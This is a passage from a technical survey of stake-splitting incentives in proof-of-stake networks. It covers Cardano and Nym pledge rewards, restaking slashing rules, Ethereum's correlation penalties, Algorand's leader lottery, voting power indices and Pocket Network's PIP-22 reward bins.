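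$$x + \frac{\alpha x^2}{B}.$$

The bonus grows with the square of the operator's stake, whereas on Cardano it grows with the cube. The table compares the loss from splitting a private node or pool in half, using $\alpha = 0.3$, the value in Diaz and colleagues' simulations.

| Stake before the split, as a share of the cap | Loss under Cardano's formula | Loss under Nym's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
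| 50% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 11.5% |

Nym's formula is the stronger deterrent for small holders but the weaker one for holders near the cap. Splitting can lose a holder more than these figures show because of how Nym selects nodes. Every hour, the network draws the nodes it will reward, and nodes with more stake have a better chance, up to the cap. If there are more candidates than places, a half-size node is drawn less often and earns less each time. The simulations use twice as many candidates as places.

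The minimum pledge adds very little. It is 1,000 tokens in the simulations, against an initial cap of about 1.04 million.

Diaz and colleagues prove the same kind of equilibrium as Brünjes and colleagues, but they expect real networks only to approximate it. An exchange with a huge stake may avoid pledging because it needs to keep tokens available, which would weaken the link between wealth and pledge that protects against splitting. Some delegators will also stay with a pool long after a better one has appeared.

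### Cardano's settings and record

Brünjes and colleagues report an early result from a Cardano test network with $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$. Operators created more than 900 pools, and the first 100 controlled about 70% of the stake. This is fairly close to the theory's prediction that 100 pools would hold all of it. But because $\alpha$ was zero, the scheme gave operators no advantage for concentrating their pledge in one pool, and we can't tell from the number of pools how many operators ran them.

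Cardano's main network has a target of 500 pools, according to *Protocol Parameters Reference*, a guide to Cardano node software. Registering a pool takes a deposit of 500 ada, Cardano's token. The full pledge bonus, by contrast, requires a pledge of 76 million ada, according to notes from Cardano's Parameter Committee for *Jan 15, 2026*.

An operator with 1 million ada therefore loses little by splitting. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, pledging the whole million to one full pool raises that pool's reward by about 0.39%. Dividing the million among ten full pools reduces the bonus to about 0.04% in each. The operator could compensate delegators for the difference by lowering the margin about a third of a percentage point. The theorem assumes that delegators notice even this small a difference in reward, but real ones might easily miss it.

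Cardano's parameter guide lists the influence of the pledge among the settings that a governance vote can change, but the main proposals in 2026 were about the minimum fee and the number of pools.

#### The minimum fee

Cardano operators must take at least 170 ada from their pool's reward in each five-day epoch before sharing the rest. This minimum fee deters splitting because an attacker can no longer attract delegators by declaring no costs, which is the cheapest attack in the model. But it can also encourage splitting, because an operator collects the fee once for every pool. If an extra pool on an existing server costs less than 170 ada per epoch to run, the fee works like the base payments discussed earlier, except that delegators pay it.

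The fee also makes small pools less attractive. It takes half the reward if a pool earns 340 ada in an epoch, but only 1% if it earns 17,000. An operator whose own stake can fill most of a new pool avoids this disadvantage, while a newcomer with little stake has to persuade delegators to accept it.

The fee has been 170 ada since October 2023, according to CardanoCube's *DRep Votes*. By the meeting of *Apr 30, 2026*, the Parameter Committee had agreed to recommend cutting it to 75 ada. According to the committee's notes, the resulting "delegator penalty" would be about 22%, similar to when Cardano introduced staking. If the penalty is the fee as a share of a pool's reward, 22% corresponds to a pool earning about 340 ada.

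The cut has failed twice. The first proposal combined it with higher memory limits for smart contracts, as Intersect's *Lowering minPoolCost and completing smart contract capacity increases* explains. It expired in September 2026 with 34.5% of pool stake in favour, short of the 51% it needed, according to DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own*. Existing operators collect the fee, so they had a reason not to support a cut, but because the vote covered both changes, it doesn't show what they thought of the fee cut alone.

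The second proposal contained only the fee cut, which pools cannot vote on. It expired in October with 44.2% support from DReps, who vote on behalf of ada holders, according to DRepTalk's *Cardano proposal to lower the minimum pool fee to 75 ada expires*.

#### Doubling the number of pools

The January notes also include a proposal to raise $k$ from 500 to 1,000. This would lower the pledge needed for the full bonus to 37.5 million ada and about double the effect of any smaller pledge on a full pool's reward. A pledge of 1 million ada would then add about 0.8% to that reward.

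Doubling $k$ halves the cap. An operator with a full pool would have to open a second one to keep all its delegators earning the same rate, and would then have to divide its pledge between the two. If every operator did this, Cardano would have twice as many pools and no new operators. The change would help newcomers only if some delegators moved to their pools.

The committee separated this proposal from the fee cut because it expected more disagreement. By early October 2026, 23 pools had voted against raising $k$ to 1,000 and 17 had voted in favour in a poll of pools, according to DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*. With only 40 votes, the poll is weak evidence of what most operators want.

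### Pledge rewards and participation

A larger pledge bonus also affects whether people stake at all. Kiayias and colleagues (2024) model holders who can each run a pool, delegate, or stay out and earn a fixed return elsewhere. The network itself sets the pools' margins so that delegators earn the same rate in every viable pool. This rate equals what the largest delegator would earn per unit of stake in a private pool with the lowest possible running cost, so no delegator can earn more by opening a private pool.

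They compare reward rules by three results:

- **Participation:** the total stake that holders pledge or delegate.
- **Expenditure:** the total amount the network pays out.
- **Decentralisation:** the smallest total pledge in any group of pools that together have at least half the active stake.

The last measure counts pledge instead of pools, so an operator can't improve it by opening pools without pledging any of their own stake. Such pools make the measure worse if they attract delegators.

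In the simulations, 1,000 holders each have between 1 and 100 units of stake, and those with at least 30 run pools. The baseline rule pays a private pool with pledge $\lambda$ a reward of $\lambda$. Other versions add a quadratic term of up to $0.05\lambda^2$, which makes the curve convex. When outside returns were high enough to keep some holders from staking, these steeper curves led more of them to stake. They raised the rate for delegators as well as the reward for operators, because the largest delegator could now earn more alone.

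The steeper curves also improved decentralisation, but the network had to pay out more. The strongest quadratic term made stable outcomes less common: the simulated choices passed the equilibrium test in 449 of 500 runs, compared with 498 under the baseline rule.

The network sometimes scored higher on decentralisation even though fewer people were taking part. This happened when outside returns rose, because delegators left and the remaining pools had more pledge relative to their total stake.

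Kiayias and colleagues do not model splitting, but their formulas show how it would affect rewards. Under the strongest quadratic term, a private pool with 60 units earns 240, while two pools with 30 units each earn 150 together. No holder in the simulations has more stake than the cap of 200, so nobody can gain by filling several private pools.

Delegation reduces the loss from splitting, as it does on Cardano. Under the baseline rule, each delegated unit raises the pool's reward by the amount of the operator's pledge. A pool with a pledge of 60 and 100 delegated units earns 6,060. If the operator divides both equally between two pools, the two pools earn 3,060 in total. If each new pool instead attracts 100 delegated units, the total returns to 6,060.

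## Splitting that pays even when rewards are proportional

Under the proportional rule, splitting doesn't change a holder's reward. But stake also exposes its owner to penalties, enters them in the lottery that picks a leader, and often carries votes. A holder may therefore split to reduce penalties, influence the lottery, or gain voting power.

### Holding stake back from an attack

Many networks punish provable faults by *slashing*, which destroys part of a node's stake. *Restaking* systems, such as EigenLayer on Ethereum, let a holder put the same stake behind several services at once, such as bridges between blockchains or feeds of outside data. The holder earns extra rewards from each service but can lose the stake by attacking any of them.

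*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies attackers who split their stake to lose less. In its model, an attack on a service succeeds if the attacking nodes hold at least a set fraction of the stake behind that service.

Suppose an attacker has staked 200 ETH on a service, and the attack needs 100 ETH of stake. If the network slashes everything in an attacking node, an attacker with one node loses all 200 ETH. An attacker with two nodes of 100 ETH each can attack with one and lose only 100 ETH, and the attack is just as successful and earns just as much.

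Chitra and colleagues distinguish two ways to split:

- **Holding stake back:** one of the holder's nodes attacks, and the others stay out.
- **Dividing the attacking stake:** several of the holder's nodes attack together.

They then compare two rules that slash only part of an attacker's stake. *Proportional slashing* takes the same fraction from every attacking node, namely the stake that the attack needed divided by the stake that took part. *Marginal slashing* takes from each node only the amount by which the attack would have fallen short without it. In the example, the attacker loses:

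| Attacker's choice | Full slashing | Marginal slashing | Proportional slashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node of 200 attacks | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| One node of 100 attacks, another stays out | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two nodes of 100 attack together | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Marginal slashing removes the gain from holding stake back, but an attacker can avoid the penalty by splitting the attacking stake between two nodes that could each have carried out the attack alone, since neither was then necessary. Proportional slashing applies the same rate to every unit of attacking stake, so splitting it across any number of nodes doesn't reduce the penalty.

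Whether proportional slashing also stops holders from keeping stake back depends on how attackers share the profit. Suppose they share it in proportion to their attacking stake. If the attack earns $\pi$ and needs $N$, a holder who commits $x$ alongside $y$ from others makes

$$\pi \cdot \frac{x}{x+y} - x \cdot \frac{N}{x+y} = (\pi - N)\,\frac{x}{x+y}.$$

This profit rises with $x$ whenever the attack earns more than it costs, so the holder does best by committing their whole stake. For example, two attackers with 200 ETH each might carry out an attack that costs 100 ETH and earns 300. If both commit everything, each collects 150 and loses 50, for a profit of 100. If one commits only half their stake, that attacker's loss falls to 33, but their share of the earnings falls to 100, leaving a profit of 67.

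Proportional slashing therefore resists both kinds of splitting when there is only one service to attack, but it does so by being lenient. An attacker with a single node loses 100 ETH instead of the 200 they would lose under full slashing, which saves them as much as splitting would have. Any rule that slashes only attacking nodes must be at least this lenient to resist splitting, because the attacker can always succeed with 100 ETH in one node and keep the rest elsewhere. If the rule took more than 100 ETH from a single node, splitting would be profitable.

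### Attacks on several services

A node that attacks several services may face a different slashing rate for each. Chitra and colleagues apply only the highest rate instead of adding them up. In their example, one attacker uses 1.5 units of stake against two services, and two others each use 1 unit against one service. The rates are 93% and 70%, so the first attacker loses 93% of its stake, or about 1.4 units.

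By holding back 0.1 units, this attacker raises the higher rate to 97% but loses slightly less in total, about 1.36 units. The saving isn't worth it if each attack earns 2 units, because the attacker's share of the profit falls from 2.4 to 2.33. Chitra and colleagues prove that holding stake back never pays under this rule if each service is profitable enough to attack. It can pay if one of the attacks would lose money on its own, or if the smallest group able to carry out an attack receives all the profit.

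They justify the maximum rule as the least slashing that brings the attackers' remaining stake down to the attack threshold on every service. For a single service, however, that principle would slash only the stake above the threshold, unlike the proportional rule in the table. An attacker who commits 200 ETH would lose 100, and one who commits exactly 100 would lose nothing, so holding stake back would be very profitable.

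The paper's main theorem states that no slashing rule can remove the incentive for both kinds of splitting in every situation if it meets three requirements:

- Dividing stake among nodes that behave identically doesn't change the total penalty.
- No node loses more than its stake or gains from the penalty.
- After slashing, the attackers have no more stake than the attack needed.

The published proof assumes that the second of two services is very profitable to attack, but under the proof's own formula, that assumption would make holding stake back less attractive. A simpler example leads to the proof's conclusion. Suppose an attacker has 300 ETH and needs 100 for an attack. If all 300 ETH is in one node, the last requirement forces the network to slash at least 200. An attacker who puts 100 ETH in a separate node and attacks with that can lose at most 100.

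The theorem is therefore narrower than it sounds. In this example, proportional slashing would take 100 ETH and leave the attacker with 200. This fails the last requirement, but proportional slashing still resists both kinds of splitting. A designer has to choose between removing the incentive to split and ensuring that attackers can't afford to try again.

A service can also restrict which nodes may join. This makes it harder to divide attacking stake, but a holder who already has several approved nodes can still divide it among them.

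Splitting can also improve an attacker's chance of success. Chitra and colleagues consider attackers who pick services at random and need only one success. Suppose half the services take 10 units of stake to attack and the other half take 100. An attacker with one node of 50 units succeeds half the time. With five nodes of 10 units, each attacking a different service, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. This comparison favours splitting because it gives the split attacker five attempts and the single node only one, even though a restaked node can back, and attack, several services at once.

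The paper finds that splitting lowers the chance of success if all the services are about equally hard to attack. It attributes this to a concave success curve, but concavity would favour splitting, as it does for rewards. A better explanation is that in a large, uniform network, nodes below a certain size nearly always fail.

### Penalties for failing together

Splitting can also weaken a penalty meant to fall more heavily on large holders. A holder can easily avoid a convex charge on each node's stake by running smaller nodes. Ethereum instead bases its largest slashing penalty on the total stake that misbehaves around the same time, so the size of each node doesn't matter.

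Ethereum slashes nodes that contradict themselves, for example by voting for two conflicting versions of the record. eth2book's *Slashing* explains that a node with balance $B$ then faces a *correlation penalty* of

$$\min\left(B,\ \frac{3SB}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is all the stake in the network and $S$ is the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after. If 1% of all stake misbehaves, each of the nodes involved loses 3% of its balance. If a third misbehaves, they lose everything. There is also a small initial penalty, now 1/4096 of the balance.

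This penalty is convex for a holder whose nodes all misbehave together. A holder with 1% of all stake loses 3% of their holding, and one with 10% loses 30%, so ten times the stake leads to a hundred times the loss. Splitting doesn't reduce the penalty, because $S$ is the same whether the holder has one node or a thousand. The network can apply the penalty without identifying the nodes' owners, because it only has to detect that the nodes misbehaved within the same few weeks.

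Rounding could have undone this. Before Ethereum allowed larger nodes, it rounded each node's correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH. When mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, examined the rule, the network had 24 million ETH staked. Suppose a holder with 204,800 ETH had misbehaved with all of it, under the old rounding:

- In 100 nodes of 2,048 ETH, each node would have lost 52 ETH, for a total of 5,200.
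- In 6,400 nodes of 32 ETH, each penalty would have come to 0.82 ETH, which rounds down to zero.

Ethereum fixed this in its Electra upgrade. The network now calculates a rate per unit of balance, then applies it to each node. At the same total stake, the holder would lose about 5,243 ETH with or without splitting.

mike and barnabé also suggested making the penalty depend on the square of the slashed share, so that holders would be less afraid of putting a lot of stake in one node. Electra kept the existing formula. The two versions are equally harsh when a third of all stake misbehaves, but the squared one is much milder below that:

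| Share of all stake slashed | Loss per node, current formula | Loss per node, squared version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |
| One third | 100% | 100% |

A squared formula would make the holder's total loss grow with the cube of their stake. It would be more convex than the current rule, but a weaker deterrent for every holder with less than a third of the total stake.

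### Extending the penalty to ordinary outages

Large-scale slashing is so rare that the correlation penalty may have little influence on how operators run their nodes. According to eth2book, no slashing led to a correlation penalty above zero while Ethereum was raising the penalty's multiplier from one to three.

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, therefore proposed a similar penalty for everyday failures in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*. A large holder often runs many nodes on one machine or internet connection, so they tend to fail together. The proposal would penalize a node more for missing a vote when an unusually large amount of other stake missed it too.

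Data on known operators supports the premise. The analysis counted how often two nodes with the same operator failed at the same moment, and compared this with made-up groups of nodes with similar failure rates. Brief failures coincided about 14.9 million times among nodes with the same operator, against 8.4 million in the made-up groups. For longer outages the difference was much smaller, 6.5 million against 6.0 million.

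The first version of the penalty had only a modest effect. In a test on past data, small stakers paid about 42% more in penalties than large ones under ordinary rules and about 40% more under the proposed rule. With a stricter deadline for votes, the gap fell from about 17% to 10%.

A 2026 revision of the formal proposal, by dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, is much stronger. It compares the stake that is offline with a moving average and multiplies an offline node's main penalty by

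$$1 + 765\,e,$$

where $e$ is the excess as a fraction of all stake. The multiplier is about 9 if an extra 1% of stake is offline and about 78 if an extra 10% is. It stops at 256, which it reaches when the excess is one third.

An operator with 1% of the stake whose nodes all go offline together for a day loses about 0.03% of its stake, or roughly 120 ETH. An operator with 10% loses around 9,000 ETH, about 75 times as much. As with slashing, the multiplier rises linearly while the operator's total loss is convex. dapplion and colleagues rejected a convex multiplier because it would weaken the deterrent for outages of 1% to 15% of the stake, the range that a single operator's choices can affect.

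They also tested the rule on four past outages. In December 2025, a fault in the Prysm software took almost 30% of the stake offline. The revised rule would have made the penalties about 45 times higher, while the earlier draft would have raised them by 1%.

The rule treats 4,000 ETH that fails together in the same way whether it is in two nodes or 125, but it can't tell whether those nodes have the same owner. This causes errors in both directions:

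- A node that happens to be offline during someone else's outage pays the higher penalty too. Six hours offline while 40% of the stake is down would cost its owner about three weeks of rewards.
- A holder can avoid the higher penalty by putting nodes on separate machines, connections and software, while keeping control of all of them.

Buterin accepts that holders may split their stake. Separate equipment costs money, which reduces the advantage of being large, and he doubts that the network's own rules can do much to make operators politically independent. But a home staker replied that hardware is only a small part of that advantage. Large operators can copy an automated setup to new machines with little extra work, while someone with one node has to monitor and repair it alone.

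The same participant suggested reducing the penalty for nodes that had declared a common operator in advance, or increasing it for those that hadn't. Either change would give holders a reason to reveal that they had split their stake, which none of the reward rules discussed so far does. The incentive would work only for nodes that are likely to fail together, since a holder with well-separated nodes would gain little by declaring them.

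Another objection is that larger penalties for being offline would make it more expensive to respond safely to software faults. In the discussion of *Analysis on ''Correlated Attestation Penalties''*, a participant noted that when two programs disagree about the correct record, the safest choice is often to stay put and accept some downtime.

Ethereum won't adopt the proposal in its planned Hegotá upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) gave it an average grade of 0.83 out of 4, calling it "not a priority" and objecting to the extra complexity. The official list for the upgrade, in *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), also marks it as declined.

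### A fair lottery with a choice of tickets

Many networks choose a leader for each round by lottery. Algorand does this without a trusted party to draw the winner, and *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake* (Ferreira, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) analyses its method.

Each round has a public random number, the *seed*. Every account combines it with a secret key to produce a ticket, a number between 0 and 1. Only the account's owner can compute the ticket, but anyone can check it once the owner publishes it.

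If the lowest ticket simply won, every account would have the same chance, and a holder could win more often by opening more accounts. The network therefore converts each ticket into a score that takes stake into account, and the lowest score wins. One suitable formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{-\ln x}{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the ticket and $\alpha$ is the account's share of the stake. With this formula, the probability that a score is above any level $y$ is $e^{-\alpha y}$. If a holder divides $\alpha$ between two accounts, the probability that both scores are above $y$ is

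$$e^{-\alpha_1 y} \cdot e^{-\alpha_2 y} = e^{-(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)y} = e^{-\alpha y}.$$

A holder who splits their stake in two has two tickets instead of one, but the better of the two scores has the same distribution as the single score did. If everyone publishes all their tickets, splitting doesn't change how often a holder wins. Ferreira and colleagues conjecture that other scoring rules with proportional winning chances also have this property. *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (2024) interprets the conjecture to mean that an attacker can't get a better score by splitting stake across wallets.

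But the winning ticket also becomes the seed for the next round, which gives holders a reason to withhold some of their tickets. If a holder's two best tickets both beat everyone else's, the holder will lead this round with either one. They can calculate what tickets each would give them in the next round, publish the one that leads to the better score, and keep the other secret.

Choosing the better of two independent draws has the same effect as doubling the holder's stake in the next round, while everyone else's stays the same. A holder with a share $p$ therefore wins that round with probability

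$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

For a holder with 10% of the stake, this is about 18% instead of 10%. Someone with a single account has only one ticket, so they can't make this choice.

Small holders rarely get this opportunity. Even if a holder with 10% of the stake spreads it across very many accounts, their two best tickets beat everyone else's in about 1% of rounds. Their chance of winning rises from 10% to 18% after those rounds, which adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to their overall share of wins.

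Ferreira and colleagues prove that a holder of any size can beat honest play with some strategy of this kind, and describe how to calculate the best one. They also prove that a holder with less than about 38% of the stake can't use such a strategy to lead every round. In many networks, a holder with more than a third can already disrupt the agreement process, so manipulating the lottery would be the smaller concern.

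Withholding may also be detectable. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) finds that manipulation of this kind can be detected statistically whenever it is profitable.

### Dividing votes

Stake often also carries votes on changes to a network. Splitting 40 votes among several nodes leaves the total at 40, but it can change voting power as calculated by standard measures.

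In a *weighted voting game*, each player has a number of votes, and a proposal passes if its supporters' votes add up to at least a required number. The *Shapley–Shubik index* measures a player's power as the probability that their votes bring the total up to that number when supporters join one at a time in random order. The *Banzhaf index* instead measures how often a player's votes decide the result across all possible groups of supporters.

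In the running example, one holder has 40 votes and sixty others have 1 each. The large holder's total power on the Shapley–Shubik index depends on how many votes a proposal needs:

| Votes needed out of 100 | One node of 40 | Two nodes of 20 | Forty nodes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 66% | 44% | 40% |
| 67 | 56% | 45% | 40% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 40% |

With a simple majority, the large holder has much more than 40% of the power, even though it has 40% of the votes, and splitting reduces that power. If a proposal needs every vote, each node has a veto, so the holder gains by having more nodes. If the holder splits its stake into forty nodes with 1 vote each, all hundred nodes are identical, so it has 40% of the power whatever share of the votes a proposal needs.

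*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives upper and lower bounds on how much splitting can change a player's power under either index. For the Shapley–Shubik index, dividing votes between two nodes can at most double a player's power, because whenever one of the nodes is decisive, the undivided player would also have been decisive in its place. Each node is therefore decisive no more often than the original player was.

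Splitting can reduce a player's power much more than it can raise it. In a game with $n$ original players, a player that splits into two nodes can see its power fall by a factor of up to $(n+1)/2$. The power can't fall further, because if the undivided player was decisive in some order, replacing it with the two nodes side by side leaves one of them decisive.

Suppose nine players have 2 votes each, so each has 11% of the power, and one of them splits into two nodes with 1 vote each:

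- **If a proposal needs all 18 votes**, the player's power rises to 20%, because they now have two of the ten vetoes.
- **If it needs 17**, their power falls to 2.2%, because a proposal can now pass without one of their nodes.

A difference of one vote in the threshold therefore determines whether splitting nearly doubles this player's power or cuts it by four-fifths.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) covers the case where several large players split their votes at once. However they divide their votes, their combined Shapley–Shubik power can't exceed twice their share of the votes. The limit on how much they can lose is only a conjecture. Under the Banzhaf index, their combined power can exceed any fixed multiple of their share.

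Finding the best split can take a lot of computation. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) gives a method for the Banzhaf index that is practical when the numbers of votes are small. It also studies players who merge, or take over other players' votes, to gain power.

These results matter most if a system pays nodes or assigns them privileges according to a power index. The index treats a holder's nodes as separate players, so it includes cases where some support a proposal and others don't. A holder who always casts all 40 votes the same way has the same influence on the outcome with one node as with 40.

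## Reward rules that favour larger nodes in running networks

People who run networks often worry less about hidden identities than about the burden of supporting too many nodes. Pocket Network, Ethereum and the AI-training system Gauntlet have all adopted rules meant to get holders to run fewer, larger nodes. Only Gauntlet uses a convex curve, which it applies to a score for work rather than to stake. Pocket Network and Ethereum weakened rules that had rewarded splitting, and relied on the cost of running extra nodes to discourage it.

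A falling number of nodes is only weak evidence that splitting has declined. The number falls when a holder combines their own nodes, but also when separate holders merge theirs or small holders quit.

### Why Pocket Network had 42,000 nodes

Pocket Network pays nodes to answer requests from applications that need data from blockchains such as Ethereum and Polygon. Each answered request is a *relay*. According to *PIP-22* (Andy-Liquify, luyzdeleon and JackALaing, 2022), nodes used to earn a fixed amount per relay. The network also assigned work without regard to stake, so stake above the minimum of 15,000 POKT, the network's token, earned nothing from relays. A holder with 60,000 POKT could expect about four times as much work from four nodes as from one.

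These extra nodes added little capacity. In the forum discussion of *PIP-22*, a participant described a Pocket node as a front that improves its owner's chance of getting work. Hundreds of these nodes can pass requests to the same full copy of Ethereum or Polygon, which does the processing. The participant had heard that about 1,000 Pocket nodes could handle one to two billion relays a day. In June 2022 the network had about 42,000 nodes, and that August it served fewer than a billion relays a day.

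Andy-Liquify and colleagues, two of whom were executives at the company behind the network, considered three other remedies:

- Raising the minimum stake would have shut out many people who ran a single node.
- Paying more for producing blocks, where stake already counted, might have drawn operators away from serving relays.
- Giving larger nodes more work would have complicated the selection process, which was already slowing the network down.

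They chose to leave the assignment of work alone and pay larger nodes more per relay.

### Bins, a ceiling and an exponent

PIP-22 sorts nodes into bins by stake. With the values that msa6867 and Andy-Liquify (2022) proposed in *PUP-21 Setting parameter values for the PIP-22 new parameter set*, a node with stake $s$ has a bin number of

$$b(s) = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{s}{15{,}000} \right\rfloor,\ 4\right),$$

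which counts complete blocks of 15,000 POKT and stops at four. The node's pay per relay is

$$r \cdot \frac{b(s)^e}{M},$$

where $r$ is the network's basic rate, $e$ is an exponent and $M$ is the same divisor for everyone. The exponent can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the curve can be linear or concave across the bins, but no setting makes it rise faster than stake. The table compares the value that msa6867 and Andy-Liquify proposed, $e = 1$, with two alternatives that came up in the forum.

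| Stake in one node | $e = 1$ | $e = 0.7$ | $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 POKT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30,000 POKT | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| 45,000 POKT | 3 | 2.16 | 1.73 |
| 60,000 POKT or more | 4 | 2.64 | 2 |

The divisor prevents the rule from creating extra tokens. An early reply to the proposal pointed out that if 1,000 nodes merge into 500 of twice the size, each serves twice as many relays at twice the rate, so the network's total payout doubles. msa6867 and Andy-Liquify therefore set $M$ to the average weight across all nodes, adjusted for how much traffic each supported blockchain carries.

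With that divisor, PIP-22 becomes the familiar rule for sharing a fixed pot. Suppose $n$ equally good nodes serve $Q$ relays in total, so each serves $Q/n$. If $w_i = b(s_i)^e$ is a node's weight, then $M$ is the sum of all weights divided by $n$, and the node earns

$$\frac{Q}{n} \cdot r \cdot \frac{w_i}{M} = rQ \cdot \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With $e = 1$, this is the proportional rule in steps, with a cap. Before costs, a holder with 60,000 POKT earns the same from one node as from four, and any gain from consolidating comes from lower running costs. msa6867 and Andy-Liquify give an example in which POKT costs $0.10 and a node in the lowest bin earns 30 POKT a day. For a holder with 60,000 POKT, the daily profit would be:

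| Hosting provider | Daily cost per node | Four nodes of 15,000 POKT | One node of 60,000 POKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | $6 | −$12 | $6 |
| Cheap | $2 | $4 | $10 |

PIP-22 kept the cap low so that hosting costs would still matter. With a cap twenty times the minimum, a full node would make 540 POKT a day at the expensive provider and 580 at the cheaper one, a difference that might be too small to make anyone switch. The low cap also means a holder with 600,000 POKT still needs ten nodes to earn on all of it. The proposal could reduce the number of nodes by at most a factor of four if total stake stayed the same.

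The proposed values passed by 19 votes to 3, according to *PUP-21 Setting parameter values for the PIP-22 new parameter set*. They took effect on 29 August 2022, according to the discussion of *PUP-25*, a later proposal to change the exponent.

### How many nodes disappeared

The number of nodes fell sharply, starting two months before the rule took effect. Most figures below come from *Ongoing Pocket Network Economics Discussion*, a 2022 forum thread, and the end-of-August count is from Pocket Network (2023).

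| Date | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2022, when PIP-22 passed | About 42,000 |
| Early July | 36,000–37,000 |
| End of August | 29,205 |
| Soon after the new rule took effect | 27,346 |

Of the 27,346 nodes in the last count, 22,294 were still in the lowest bin and 3,908 were in the highest. Adding up the nodes' bin numbers gives about 40,900 units of 15,000 POKT. If all that stake had been in minimum-size nodes, the network would have had almost as many nodes as in June. This suggests that much of the missing stake had moved into larger nodes rather than left the network. The calculation probably overstates the effect of PIP-22, though, because some nodes already had large stakes to compete to produce blocks.

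The timing also points to PIP-22. On the day it passed, a large provider announced it would withdraw most of its nodes to reorganise them, and 5,000 to 6,000 nodes left the network in two days. Withdrawing stake took 21 days, so operators had a reason to start withdrawing before the new rule took effect.

But two changes besides PIP-22 could each have driven out unprofitable nodes. The token's price had fallen from about $3.11 to $0.06 within months, and the network was cutting the number of new tokens it paid out. A participant in the discussion of *PUP-25* complained that so many changes had come at once that nobody could isolate the effect of any one of them.

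One of those changes, a program called LeanPOKT, worked against consolidation. It lets many nodes on one machine share a single copy of the blockchain data, which makes extra nodes much cheaper. msa6867 estimated that someone with 100 minimum-size nodes, each costing $100 a month, would save $7,500 a month by merging them into 25, and about $8,400 by running all 100 through LeanPOKT. During the debate on PIP-22, a participant called Addison had predicted that such software would remove most of the incentive to merge.

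An operator with more than 500 nodes thought even the starting figure of $100 was far too high. They had paid about $17 a month per node before LeanPOKT and less than half that afterwards. msa6867 said the smaller network saved over $1.7 million a month, but at $17 per node the saving would be below $0.3 million.

The same operator found that over a few weeks, four nodes of 15,000 POKT together earned about 22% more than one of 60,000. If that lasted, splitting would be profitable before counting any difference in costs. But the result could have been chance, because the network assigns work at random. To check, the operator planned a 60-day test with 250 identically configured nodes, in four groups with about 1.8 million POKT each. This test would be much better evidence than the network's total node count, because it varies only the number of nodes for the same owner, hardware and total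 stake.

### The dispute over small operators

Before the vote, msa6867 argued for an exponent of 0.5. With linear weights, everyone who could afford it would go straight to the cap, whatever their costs, and msa6867 thought it would be more honest simply to raise the minimum stake. Square roots would let the best number of nodes depend on what each one costs. In msa6867's example, a holder has 60,000 POKT and a minimum-size node earns 40 POKT a day:

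| Daily cost per node | Profit from four nodes | Profit from one node |
|---|---|---|
| 40 POKT, for a rented node | 0 | 40 |
| 5 POKT, for the holder's own machine | 140 | 75 |

The holder who rents would merge nodes, while the one with cheap hardware would keep four. msa6867 saw this as an advantage, since the network could lower the exponent to attract more nodes when demand grew. Unlike most designers, msa6867 wanted some holders to split. But few people in the forum knew how a non-linear rule would behave, so msa6867 agreed to start with linear weights.

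Another participant denied that linear weights were unfair to small operators. They compared small operators' somewhat higher running costs per token to the higher percentage fee on a small transfer.

After the rule took effect, participants argued about the divisor. The average weight was about 1.5, so pay per relay for a minimum-size node fell by a third. A node with 60,000 POKT received about 2.7 times the old rate, though one holder had expected four times. msa6867 replied that the reduction only cancelled a temporary gain. Nodes that stayed while others left over the summer had served more relays at the old rate.

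In *PUP-25*, RawthiL objected that the divisor took back too much, and estimated that minimum-size nodes were losing at least 15% of their rewards. The divisor rests on the assumption that a node taking part in 50% more work sessions also serves 50% more relays. A summary in the discussion of *PUP-25* explains why this may be wrong for fast nodes. At the start of each session the network hasn't yet measured which nodes are fastest, so the fast ones lose some relays to slower ones. A small, fast node now has to go through more of these session starts to earn the same amount.

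Andy-Liquify answered that nodes of equal quality earn the same per token in every bin. RawthiL agreed, but was comparing small nodes' rewards with what they had earned before the change, not with the rewards of large nodes. msa6867 suggested that the loss came from stronger competition for everyone, since many operators had improved their service over the summer. RawthiL's data came from a period when these changes overlapped, so it is hard to know how much of the loss the divisor caused.

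RawthiL proposed lowering the exponent to 0.7. Four nodes of 15,000 POKT would then earn about 52% more than one of 60,000, by the earlier formula for power curves. msa6867 warned that with LeanPOKT available, even an exponent of 0.8 would "all but kill consolidation". Another critic asked who would compensate holders who had given up 21 days of rewards to merge their nodes and might have to give up another 21 days' rewards to split them.

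Some participants doubted that the network needed fewer nodes. One wrote in the discussion of *PUP-25* that small nodes provide up to four times as much capacity for the same stake, and that having many of them is fine if operators can run them cheaply. RawthiL eventually put the proposal on hold, partly because nodes had become so cheap that PIP-22 hardly mattered to small operators any more. PIP-22 had deterred splitting only through the cost of running extra nodes, and most of that cost had disappeared.

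### Ethereum's higher limit

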